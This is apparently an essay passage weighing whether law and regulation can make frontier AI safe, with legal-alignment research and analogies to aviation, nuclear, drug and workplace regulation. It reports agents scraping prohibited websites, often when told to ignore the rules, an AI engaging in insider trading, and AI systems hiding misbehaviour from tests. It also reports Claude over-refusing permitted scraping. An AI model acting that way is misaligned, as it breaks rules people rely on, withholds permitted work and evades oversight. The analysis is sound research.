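The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has a related argument that doesn't depend on undecidability. He calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through. Wiles, who quotes this definition from Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002), expects any complex system of rules to be irreducible. Drafters could not then work out the consequences of their rules in advance and would have to discover them by putting the rules into effect.

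Wolfram's best-known example is a pattern called Rule 30. It starts with a row of white cells with a single black cell in the middle. At each step, every cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The result looks irregular, and nobody knows a shortcut for calculating the colour of the middle cell after a very large number of steps.

Yet some facts about Rule 30 are easy to prove without running it. Black can spread by at most one cell per step, so after 1,000 steps every cell more than 1,000 places from the middle must still be white. Safety rules often need only a limit of this kind. An official who can't predict what a model will write may still be able to establish that it has no means of transferring money from a bank.

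Writing about coded law, Wiles similarly accepts that Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking all rule systems, but he thinks drafters can use restricted languages in which the useful checks remain possible. Programmers already do this with type checkers, which reject certain mistakes, such as adding a number to a name, before a program runs.

Irreducibility is a greater problem when the danger lies in the details of what a system does, as with an agent that persuades people or writes software. Without a proven limit on what such a system can do, the main way to check it is to run it and watch, but a test covers only the situations testers arrange.

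### Law as a learning system

All these comparisons treat law as a fixed text, although courts and agencies keep changing it. Some legal scholars therefore compare law with a model's training rather than with the finished model. *Evolutionary Interpretation* (Deakin and Markou, 2022) describes both as ways of fitting a system to its environment by trial and error. In law, new disputes supply variation, courts select among the possible answers, and precedent retains the ones they choose. In machine learning, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

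Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, likens backpropagation to appeals, in which higher courts correct the mistakes of lower ones. But he argues that legal reasoning is also forward-looking in a way that machine learning doesn't capture. Judges extend existing concepts to facts that no earlier case involved, and sometimes depart from a precedent while applying it. Whether current models can do this has to be tested and can't be inferred from how they learn. Models trained on past text do produce plausible arguments about new facts, but those arguments aren't necessarily good.

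Two of his other contrasts are more useful for understanding regulation. The first, which he takes from the researcher Reuben Binns, is that a higher court can change the law for all similar cases by overruling one old precedent, whereas one new example in a model's training data is added to the rest and may change very little. A regulator who finds a dangerous output therefore can't assume that training the model on a corrected version of it will remove the whole class of such outputs.

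The other contrast, from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, is between expectations that people revise when events contradict them and expectations that people keep. A forecaster who expects dry weather and sees rain revises the forecast, whereas a court that sees a theft treats it as a violation and keeps the law against stealing. A model trained only to predict drivers' behaviour would learn that many of them exceed the speed limit, which would improve its predictions. Developers can train a model to follow the limit anyway, but they have to take that aim from a source other than the record of what drivers do. For the same reason, Johnston preferred enacted law to values learned by watching people.

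A body of rules also takes longer to correct than a model. Training can correct a model's errors on trillions of tokens before anyone uses it, while courts have to wait for disputes. A court ruling on AI changes a model only if the developer responds, for example by retraining it.

### Using machine learning to write finer rules

If human drafters can't write rules as detailed as a model, perhaps a model could write them. Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie propose something close to this in *The Legal Singularity* (2023). They expect computers to replace vague legal standards with detailed specifications, until practically every legal question has an immediate and just answer. As evidence that this is feasible, they report that their own models predict the outcome of one type of American tax case with more than 90% accuracy.

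Markou replies that a record of predicting past decisions doesn't show that a model can decide new kinds of cases. This problem is especially serious for frontier AI, where there are few decisions to learn from. He also argues that the proposal would shift discretion over terms like "reasonable" from judges to engineers, who would choose the training data, the features that count and the thresholds, and that citizens would find those choices harder to challenge in court. He concedes that existing law is slow, expensive and unequal, which is the strongest part of Aidid and Alarie's case.

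In an earlier article, Alarie wrote that such a legal system would be "beyond the complete understanding of any person". Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, object that people could no longer subject its decisions to moral scrutiny. Existing law is also too long for any one person to read, but its individual sections are readable. If a model generated rules as intricate as its own parameters, the law might match the complexity of AI but would no longer be Johnston's "white box".

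## Can existing law serve as the rulebook an AI system follows?

Developers could build AI systems that obey existing law, instead of having machines write rules that nobody can read. Johnston favoured this approach, and Nay (2023) explains in *Law Informs Code* how law might help. Developers can score a system's choices in only a small sample of situations, and the system must choose for itself in the rest. Legislators and the parties to contracts cannot foresee every case either, and Nay thinks AI systems could learn from how they deal with this, for example through legal standards and methods of interpretation.

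Law would also help settle whose values a system should follow. Nay argues that law has an authoritative way to combine many people's views into one answer, which developers would lack if they surveyed the public, paid people to label actions as ethical or unethical, or relied on their own beliefs. He accepts that law partly reflects who held power in the past, but considers it the most legitimate source available.

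*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* compares law in its usual role to an umpire who calls fouls, and proposes making it a coach too, by using statutes and court decisions as material for machine learning. Cullen O'Keefe calls the result "law-following AI" and, in a definition that Nay quotes, describes it as a system designed to "rigorously comply with some defined set of human-originating rules" using legal methods of interpretation.

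### What law would supply

Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to take rules, methods of interpretation and institutional structures from law. An agent that builds a website, for example, would respect copyright as a human web designer must, even if copyright law places no duty on the agent itself. The developer would have to decide which country's law the agent should follow, since an agent might run on a server in Ireland, work for a user in Brazil and harm someone in Canada. The developer would also have to choose which areas of law to include and how certain compliance must be.

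How an AI system interprets its rules matters when the rules are vague. Suppose a developer instructs a system to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to use public information to identify who runs an anonymous account. The system could compare the request with earlier cases, as a judge would, or consider what the instruction was meant to achieve.

Legal institutions offer ways to divide authority and settle disputes. Agency law requires people who act on behalf of others to stay within the authority their client gave them, and sometimes to ask for clarification. An AI assistant that handles a user's money could follow the same principles. Courts usually have to give reasons for their decisions, which allows people to challenge them. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems should also have to justify high-stakes decisions, though they warn that present methods of explaining a model's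 output are often unreliable.

Developers have already used some of this material. Anthropic trains its AI model Claude on a document it calls a constitution, whose first version drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The 2026 version lists "hard constraints", but Kolt notes that obeying the law is not among them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every model's constitution could in principle be required to begin with a section that takes precedence over the rest. Kolt suggests that law could serve as that section.

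### Interpreting an AI constitution

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an AI system's behavior can depend on how it interprets its rules. The language model GPT-4 was given control of an imaginary elevator, bound by Asimov's three laws, and told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. Told later that some time had passed, it let them out under the same rules because it judged that further confinement would do more harm than good.

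Inconsistent readings can also affect training. In Anthropic's original method, a model criticises a draft answer against a randomly chosen principle and revises it, and developers train a new model on the revisions. A model also judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and these judgments guide further training. If the principle is vague, the judgments may conflict.

To test whether AI models interpret rules consistently, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations, and tried twelve instructions telling the models how to interpret the rules. The instructions were based on ones that judges use,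 such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. Disagreement generally fell, but some instructions helped only with certain rules.

In a second experiment, a model reworded five rules to reduce disagreement among twelve simulated interpreters. Disagreement was measured by Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. The rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.413, about what it would be if one interpreter in twelve dissented every time. A version with the instruction to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered the average to 0.033.

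However, rewording can make a rule easier to agree on by requiring less. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revision only forbids answers that promote or condone them. A cake recipe satisfies the revision but arguably not the original. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency but does not guarantee that a rule does what its author intended.

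### Do agents obey the rules they read?

A system can interpret a rule correctly and still break it. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents obey website rules against scraping, the automated collection of a site's content. These rules appear in a site's terms of service, which are a contract with its users, and in a file called robots.txt, which tells automated visitors what they may access. The researchers asked six agents to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping, and varied the wording of the request. They also gave 180 people a similar task, with each person deciding whether to press a button to scrape 15 sites. The table gives the share of prohibited sites that each agent, or the human group, did not scrape.

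| | Plain request | Links to the rules | Full text and strong legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
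| Humans | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | not tested |

Reading a site's rules did not make GPT-5.2 follow them. When the request included links, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but still scraped most of the sites. Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited it, but when told to ignore the rules, it also refused 98.5% of a separate group of 269 sites that did not prohibit scraping. Because it treated the two groups almost identically, it was probably reacting to the wording of the request. People were also overcautious, refusing to scrape 38.9% of the permitted sites after a plain request.

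Imperial and colleagues attribute most of the violations to poor interpretation. In about 70% of the cases where an agent gave a reason, it had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. That is a serious mistake, because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites had a ban only in their terms. But the agents gave a reason for only 535 of the 1,260 violations the researchers examined, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. Misreading also cannot explain why most agents scraped when users told them to ignore the rules.

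Agents might take a ban on fraud more seriously than less serious rules such as those on scraping, but Kolt and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system engaged in insider trading. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also reports that agents tend to put completing the task ahead of the law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) suggests that agents learn this when developers reward visible success without checking how the agent achieved it. This paper introduces a test in which finishing a task conflicts with rules drawn from texts such as the European Union's data protection law. The test examines every step the agent takes.

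Supporters of legal alignment can reply that developers have hardly tried it yet. A warning in the prompt raised Claude's compliance from almost nothing to 85.9%, and developers could build such warnings into their systems. Even at that rate, an agent sent to 1,000 prohibited sites would scrape about 140 of them. Tests may also become less informative as systems improve. Some agents can already tell when they are being tested, and Kolt adds that a more capable agent might avoid obvious violations while committing ones that are hard for people to detect. He suggests using AI systems to check one another, but concedes that this also has risks.

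### Harmful acts that are legal

Even if an AI system obeyed the law perfectly, many harms would remain possible, because much harmful conduct is legal. In most American states, for example, a passer-by has no general duty to rescue a drowning stranger. Kolt and colleagues accept this point and describe law as a "lower bound" that other methods of making AI safe must build on. That reply is reasonable, but it means developers still need a source of values besides law.

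AI systems need a standard beyond the law when the law itself is wrong. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. But a system that chooses which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law, which is one of the main reasons for relying on law. They suggest international human rights law as a possible check. Someone would still have to decide when a human right overrides a statute, and governments often disagree about that.

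### Laws written for people

Law also depends on people's fear of punishment. Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI is not moved by sanctions and is not a legal person, so calling its behaviour legal or illegal is a "category mistake". That goes too far because, as Kolt argues, conduct can break the law whatever the agent's legal status. But Veitch identifies a real enforcement problem, which is that officials may be unable to find anyone to punish if an agent controls its own funds on a decentralised network.

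Officials could try to punish the agent by disabling it or confiscating its assets, but Kolt doubts this would work. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, people may be unable to shut down a system more capable than they are, and the threat may not deter a system whose motives differ from a human's. He also considers a different basis for obedience, which Hart called the "internal point of view". People who take this view use the law as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct, even when they expect no punishment. Kolt thinks it would be very difficult to build an AI system that does the same, or to distinguish it from one that merely behaves lawfully.

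Many laws also refer to human states of mind. One proposal is to define "intent" for algorithms. A simpler one is to forbid an AI system to do anything that would be illegal if a human did it, but this does not avoid the problem entirely. A false forecast may be fraud or an honest mistake depending on what its human author knew, so someone must still decide what counts as knowledge in an AI system.

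Finally, legislators did not write existing law for billions of agents making rapid decisions that are each harmless but destructive in combination. Kolt replies that law has long dealt with corporations and governments, which are also far more powerful than any individual, though he calls its record with them mixed. Legislatures can also amend the law, but developers would then have to update their systems and tests.

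### The spirit of the law

The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines giving an AI system the world's financial data and all its laws, and telling it to make the "maximum profit legally". He expects it to find loopholes, some of them beyond human understanding. Having the system follow the spirit of the law may be a circular remedy, because a system that can do so may already have much of what law was supposed to supply. It must understand what the lawmakers cared about to recognise that an unforeseen scheme defeats a law's purpose, and it must be willing to give up the profit.

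Understanding a value is different from holding it. A civil servant can faithfully carry out a policy she voted against, because she understands its purpose and is committed to doing her job. An AI system might similarly need only a general commitment to apply the law in good faith, and could then look up particular values in statutes and court decisions. The developer would have to instill only that commitment instead of a long list of values. But law cannot supply the commitment, because a system without it has no reason to follow a statute that requires it.

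### If AI systems made and enforced the law

Using law to control AI also assumes that people control the law. In 2023 a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation, and the United Arab Emirates has announced plans to do so nationally. Kolt considers what would happen if far more capable systems took over this work.

The law could first become less stable, because AI systems might change it faster than people could learn it. A full-time reader could still keep up with the growth of American federal law, but not with the volume of law that AI systems could write. AI systems might also give reasons that people could not follow, or require precautions that no human could take.

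AI could also make law less public. If a system adjusted its rules from moment to moment, nobody could look up the rule that applied to them, and two people might face different rules for the same act. Kolt argues that such rules would be arbitrary power rather than law. He acknowledges that AI might instead make the law more consistent, which would arguably strengthen the rule of law.

A system that helped to write the law could also weaken the rules that bind it, for example by drafting lenient regulations for online transactions it was going to make. Different agencies and courts might rely on the same few models and so repeat the same errors. Anthropic credits several Claude models as co-authors of Claude's constitution, which is a small precedent for AI systems helping to write their own rules.

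Using AI to enforce the law would bring other dangers. Officials now detect only some violations, which leaves room for civil disobedience. If AI systems caught every minor offence, Kolt warns, people who wanted to challenge a law could be punished before they could make their case. The companies or governments that controlled the systems would gain enormous power. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving important legal decisions to humans. Without such limits, the law could no longer serve as an independent check on AI.

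### What the size of the law contributes

Existing law gives developers far more detail than an AI constitution with a few dozen principles. Court decisions are especially useful because they show how general words apply to particular facts, often after both sides have argued the question. The volume of text is not an obstacle because American federal law is tiny compared with a model's training data.

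But developers already train models on large collections of statutes and court decisions, so the agents that scraped nearly every prohibited site after a plain request had probably learned a great deal of law. Adding more legal text would increase their knowledge without making them more inclined to obey, and it could make the relevant rule harder to find. On most of the prohibited sites, the agents had only two documents to check, and they often relied on the one that contained no ban.

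## Did regulation make other dangerous technologies safe?

Governments can regulate AI developers even if AI systems do not reliably follow the law themselves. Supporters of such regulation often point to aircraft, nuclear reactors, medicines and banks, where governments have placed duties on firms for decades. Flying and most medicines are now very safe, but it is harder to establish how much regulation contributed to that safety and whether the same methods would work for frontier AI.

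### Civil aviation

A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until an aviation authority issues a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the authority's technical requirements. The manufacturer supplies evidence from calculations, ground tests and test flights. After a crash, the Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires the country where it happened to investigate. The investigators look for causes rather than someone to blame, and authorities can then order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

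According to MIT News, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of 39, halving about every nine years.

The latest annual figures are more mixed. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, counted four fatal accidents on scheduled flights by larger aeroplanes in 2025, down from ten in 2024. The rate fell to 0.11 per million departures, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of the 2025 deaths to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad. Because a single crash can change the total this much, averages over several years are more reliable. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Its definition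 of an accident covers some flights outside regular schedules, which may explain why it counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, twice as many as ICAO.

The worst recent failure of certification was the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Nuclear power

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor and keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. They can walk around the site every day, whereas most regulators visit factories only occasionally.

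The world's power reactors have together run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year. They have had three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. Three accidents are too few to measure the risk precisely. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000 reactor-years. The NRC's goal for serious damage to a reactor core is at most one case in 10,000 reactor-years, which is within that range, so seven decades of operation are not enough to show whether the world's reactors meet it.

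At Fukushima, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded a plant whose designers had planned for less than six. An inquiry by Japan's parliament called the accident "man-made" and found that the regulator had been too close to the operator. The regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power.

### Medicines

Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to prove in controlled trials that a new medicine is effective as well as safe before selling it. A firm usually tests the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred patients, and finally several thousand, some of whom receive a placebo or an existing treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the benefits justify the risks.

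Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017 that manufacturers had withdrawn only three for safety reasons. But about a third had a safety problem after approval that led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or an official safety notice.

Many of these problems are too rare for a trial to reveal. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 5% chance of missing it (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Among 20 million users, the same side effect would harm 20,000 people. An increase in a common illness is also hard to notice because doctors already expect to see many cases. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham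 and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

### Banking

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its shareholders, who bear losses first. If a bank with $100 million of loans loses $5 million, it can still repay all its depositors and lenders if it had $10 million of capital, but not if it had $4 million. Since 1988, international agreements known as the Basel accords have set minimum levels of capital, which are higher for riskier assets.

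Unlike air accidents, bank failures have not declined steadily. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, but fewer than ten failed in most years from the mid-1940s to the 1970s. Then about 1,600 failed between 1980 and 1994, and 465 between 2008 and 2012. Only two failed in 2024, but these counts don't reflect the size of the banks. Three banks that failed in the spring of 2023 together held more than $500 billion in assets, more than all 25 that failed in 2008.

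The financial crisis of 2008 was the most serious failure of the capital rules. Several large banks met their requirements shortly before they collapsed or needed a rescue, partly because they had arranged their assets so that the rules required little capital. The Basel accords also cannot explain why banking crises were rare in the decades after the Second World War, because the accords came later. Deposit insurance, which Congress created in 1933, is a better explanation, since insured savers have less reason to rush to withdraw their money.

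### Comparing places with and without a rule

Occasionally two countries regulate the same product differently, and comparing them gives better evidence of regulation's effect than a falling accident rate does. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and several thousand children there were born with severe deformities because their mothers had taken it during pregnancy. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve it. The FDA knows of 17 affected children whose mothers obtained the drug in the United States, although the country had more than three times as many people as West Germany. The American manufacturer had wanted to sell thalidomide, so regulation almost certainly prevented thousands of injuries.

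The effect of regulation is harder to isolate in aviation. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by their safety records, and found that passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Weak oversight is one possible reason. In ICAO's audits, the world's aviation authorities score 69% on average and do worst at resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. But poor countries may also have worse runways and older aircraft.

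Regions that complete more of their accident investigation reports do not consistently have fewer accidents. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023. African countries completed 19%, and African airlines had the highest accident rate, averaging 9.37 per million flights. The countries of the former Soviet bloc that IATA groups together completed 81%, more than any other region, but their airlines had 2.26 accidents per million flights. North Asia completed 67%, and its airlines had 0.18. These figures do not prove that investigations are useless, because a report published in one country can help airlines everywhere, which also makes comparing regions a poor way to measure what investigations achieve.

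### Random inspections in California

Workplace safety provides stronger evidence. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others that were eligible but not selected. Each inspected firm was paired with one from the same industry and region, and if several were available, with the one closest in number of employees.

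Levine (2012) explained the design to a congressional subcommittee in testimony with the same title. Inspectors usually visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not anyone inspects. Random selection removes both problems. The researchers counted injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, instead of firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better records, which can look like a rise in injuries.

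| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | −17.7% to −2.1% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −51.3% to −8.3% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The employment estimate suggests that any job losses were small, but the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall.

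Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Compensation had cost these firms an average of $25,253 a year, so a 26% reduction would save about $33,000 over five years. He then added two to five dollars of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of compensation. That ratio came from an insurance company's survey of executives, so most of the estimated saving depends on their opinions.

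Levine also described the study to Congress as a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence, but the US Department of Labor rated the evidence only "moderate". Cal/OSHA had selected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to construct the comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms to visit, and a few firms in the comparison group may have been selected and then skipped. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes a serious bias less likely.

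### Later studies of inspections

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4% over about four years. The p-value was 0.07, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about seven times in 100.

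That estimate may be too low, because within the next three years federal inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it would prevent the most.

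Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate at which the federal programme targeted them for inspection. These workplaces should otherwise be much alike. Inspections reduced injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer, but only in the following year. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, pooled earlier studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. Few of those studies used random selection, which may be why their pooled effect is so much larger.

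A reduction of 4% to 10% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the workplaces inspected. The whole legal regime may achieve much more, because uninspected firms had to follow the same rules and knew an inspector might come. Levine acknowledges that his method cannot measure the effect of that threat or of rules that firms obey without inspections.

The federal estimates imply that a typical workplace in the lottery had about five serious injuries a year. Researchers could detect a change of a few percent only because injuries were so common. A regulator trying to prevent a disaster that might happen once in a century could not evaluate its inspections this way.

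### Liability, insurance, engineering and reputation

Liability, insurance, new machinery and reputation affected inspected and uninspected firms in California alike, so they probably do not explain the difference between the two groups. But these factors may explain much of the long-run improvement in safety. In Germany, fatal accidents at work fell from 0.072 per million working hours in 1970 to 0.007 in 2023. Schubert and colleagues write that automation and the shift to less dangerous industries also reduce injuries and deaths. They repeat an American trade union federation's claim that the US workplace safety law has saved more than 712,000 lives, but that number depends on a guess about how many workers would have died without the law.

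Engineers also deserve much of the credit for safer flying. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* names the new technologies that came with each generation of aircraft as a key reason for the decline, though Airbus has an interest in saying so. Barnett suggests a combination of better technology, such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of American safety agencies. These causes overlap, since engineers invented collision-avoidance systems but Congress made them compulsory on airliners after a 1986 collision between two aircraft over a suburb of Los Angeles killed 82 people.

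Insurance gives firms a reason to be careful even without inspections. Employers with many injuries generally pay higher premiums for workers' compensation. Lawsuits can add to the pressure, as when Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx. Liability is a less convincing explanation for nuclear safety, because nuclear law often limits what an operator must pay after an accident, which gives the operator less reason to spend money on prevention.

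The effect of reputation on safety is harder to separate from that of good management. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit is private, and airlines may want to pass it to reassure passengers and business partners. But well-run airlines also find it easier to pass, so the gap overstates the audit's effect. Levine makes the same objection to a voluntary federal safety programme whose members boast of low injury rates, since a firm needs a low rate to join.

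Regulation clearly caused some of the improvement in these industries, but nobody has measured how much over the long run. The case for regulation is strongest where it forced firms to take steps they had not chosen, such as waiting for better evidence on thalidomide or fitting collision-avoidance systems.

### Would the same methods work for frontier AI?

Regulators did best where people could see and count failures. A plane crash is obvious, and ICAO and IATA both divide the number of accidents by the number of flights, though they disagree about which accidents to include. Some AI failures are just as visible, but others may go unnoticed, such as an agent misleading an investor, and AI systems have at times concealed misbehaviour in tests. There is also no agreed unit of AI use, equivalent to a flight, for calculating a failure rate. The duty to report serious incidents under the European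 Union's AI Act could help count the failures that developers notice.

Aircraft designs also change slowly, which gives regulators time to learn from them. To show with 95% confidence that a new type of airliner has no more than one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, that type would have to complete almost 17 million flights without one. All the world's airlines together take about five months to fly that many. Regulators cannot wait for such proof, so they rely on decades of experience with similar wings, engines and controls. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing still builds its descendants. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, so a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next.

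A manufacturer builds hundreds or thousands of aircraft to one design, so a lesson from one crash can protect all the others. AI is similar because many copies of a model run at once and a developer can update all the copies it controls. However, identical copies also fail in the same way at the same time. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

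The hazards of flying are physical and mostly familiar. According to ICAO, five types of accident, including mid-air collisions and loss of control, accounted for more than half of fatal accidents in 2025. Physical hazards such as mountains don't adapt when an authority requires terrain warning systems. Bankers sometimes respond to new rules by finding risks that the rules don't cover, which may be one reason for banking's worse record. An AI system that can plan or recognise a test is more like a banker in this respect, and its developer also has commercial reasons to look for gaps in the rules.

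Finally, aviation regulators could learn from disasters because each one killed at most a few hundred people, left wreckage to examine and did not end the industry. Many AI accidents will be like this, and developers can keep detailed records of what a system did. But regulators cannot use trial and error for the largest harms people fear from AI, because the first such accident might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. They would have to learn from near misses and tests instead.

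Frontier AI therefore meets some of these conditions in part and others hardly at all. It comes closest to meeting them for ordinary failures of widely used systems, such as errors by an assistant that handles money, and is furthest from meeting them for new and catastrophic failures.

### What studies of the analogies recommend

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz calls those on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic". Some recommend a single regulator with deep technical expertise, or rules that make developers report accidents and near misses. One proposes requiring AI developers to show that certain risks are below a set level, as in modern nuclear regulation. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable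 method for estimating the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

Hatz lists many differences between AI and nuclear technology, including the speed of AI progress, the leading role of private firms, and the greater difficulty of monitoring software than nuclear material. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it can also show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not support the argument from existing law, which holds only if the technologies are alike in the ways that made regulation work.

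Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that industry bodies have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. They think similar bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, could use AI firms' expertise to reduce risks. If they are right, the industries deserve some of the credit people give to government regulation. But these bodies worked alongside regulators who could ground an airline or close a reactor, so their success is weak evidence that AI firms would do as well without such regulators.

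Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, firms must show that their products are safe enough, and outside inspectors check. She finds that AI relies mainly on firms governing themselves. Europe and some American states have since placed binding duties on developers, but most of those duties let the developer judge how much risk is acceptable.

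Rules about information may transfer more easily than limits on risk. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points to clinical trials and aviation, where compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports produce reliable information that firms' own incentives would not. The paper simulates the market for AI tests and mentions this only briefly, but the history of thalidomide supports the point. Before she knew that the drug caused birth defects, Kelsey thought the manufacturer's evidence was inadequate, and the law allowed her to keep the drug off the market while she asked for more.

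## What can a regulator find out about a technical system?

Frances Kelsey had to judge thalidomide from evidence its manufacturer supplied, and most regulators are in a similar position. A firm designs the product, runs the tests and hears the first complaints, so it usually knows more about the dangers than any official. It may also prefer that officials know less, because an official who learns more may order an expensive change or delay the launch.

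The gap between what a manufacturer knows and what a regulator can find out is small for a crib, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission can buy in a shop and take apart. It is much wider for a frontier AI model. Officials can use the released version like anyone else, but they do not normally see the training data, the developer's internal test results or its unreleased models. Dave and colleagues point out that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and have to rely on published scores, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage.

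### Inspections, reports, audits and tests

An inspector sees how a place is running on the day of the visit. Inspection works well for visible dangers, such as medication errors in nursing homes. In a data centre, an inspector would see rows of computers that look the same whether the model running on them is harmless or dangerous.

Reporting duties cover events that no inspector witnesses, but people can report only what they have noticed and recognised as important. In October 2018 the crew of a new Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia struggled with software that kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told them how to switch off power to the part of the tail that the software was moving, and they landed safely. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the captain entered several warnings in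 the maintenance log but did not mention the switches that had saved the aircraft. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft without that information, and it crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

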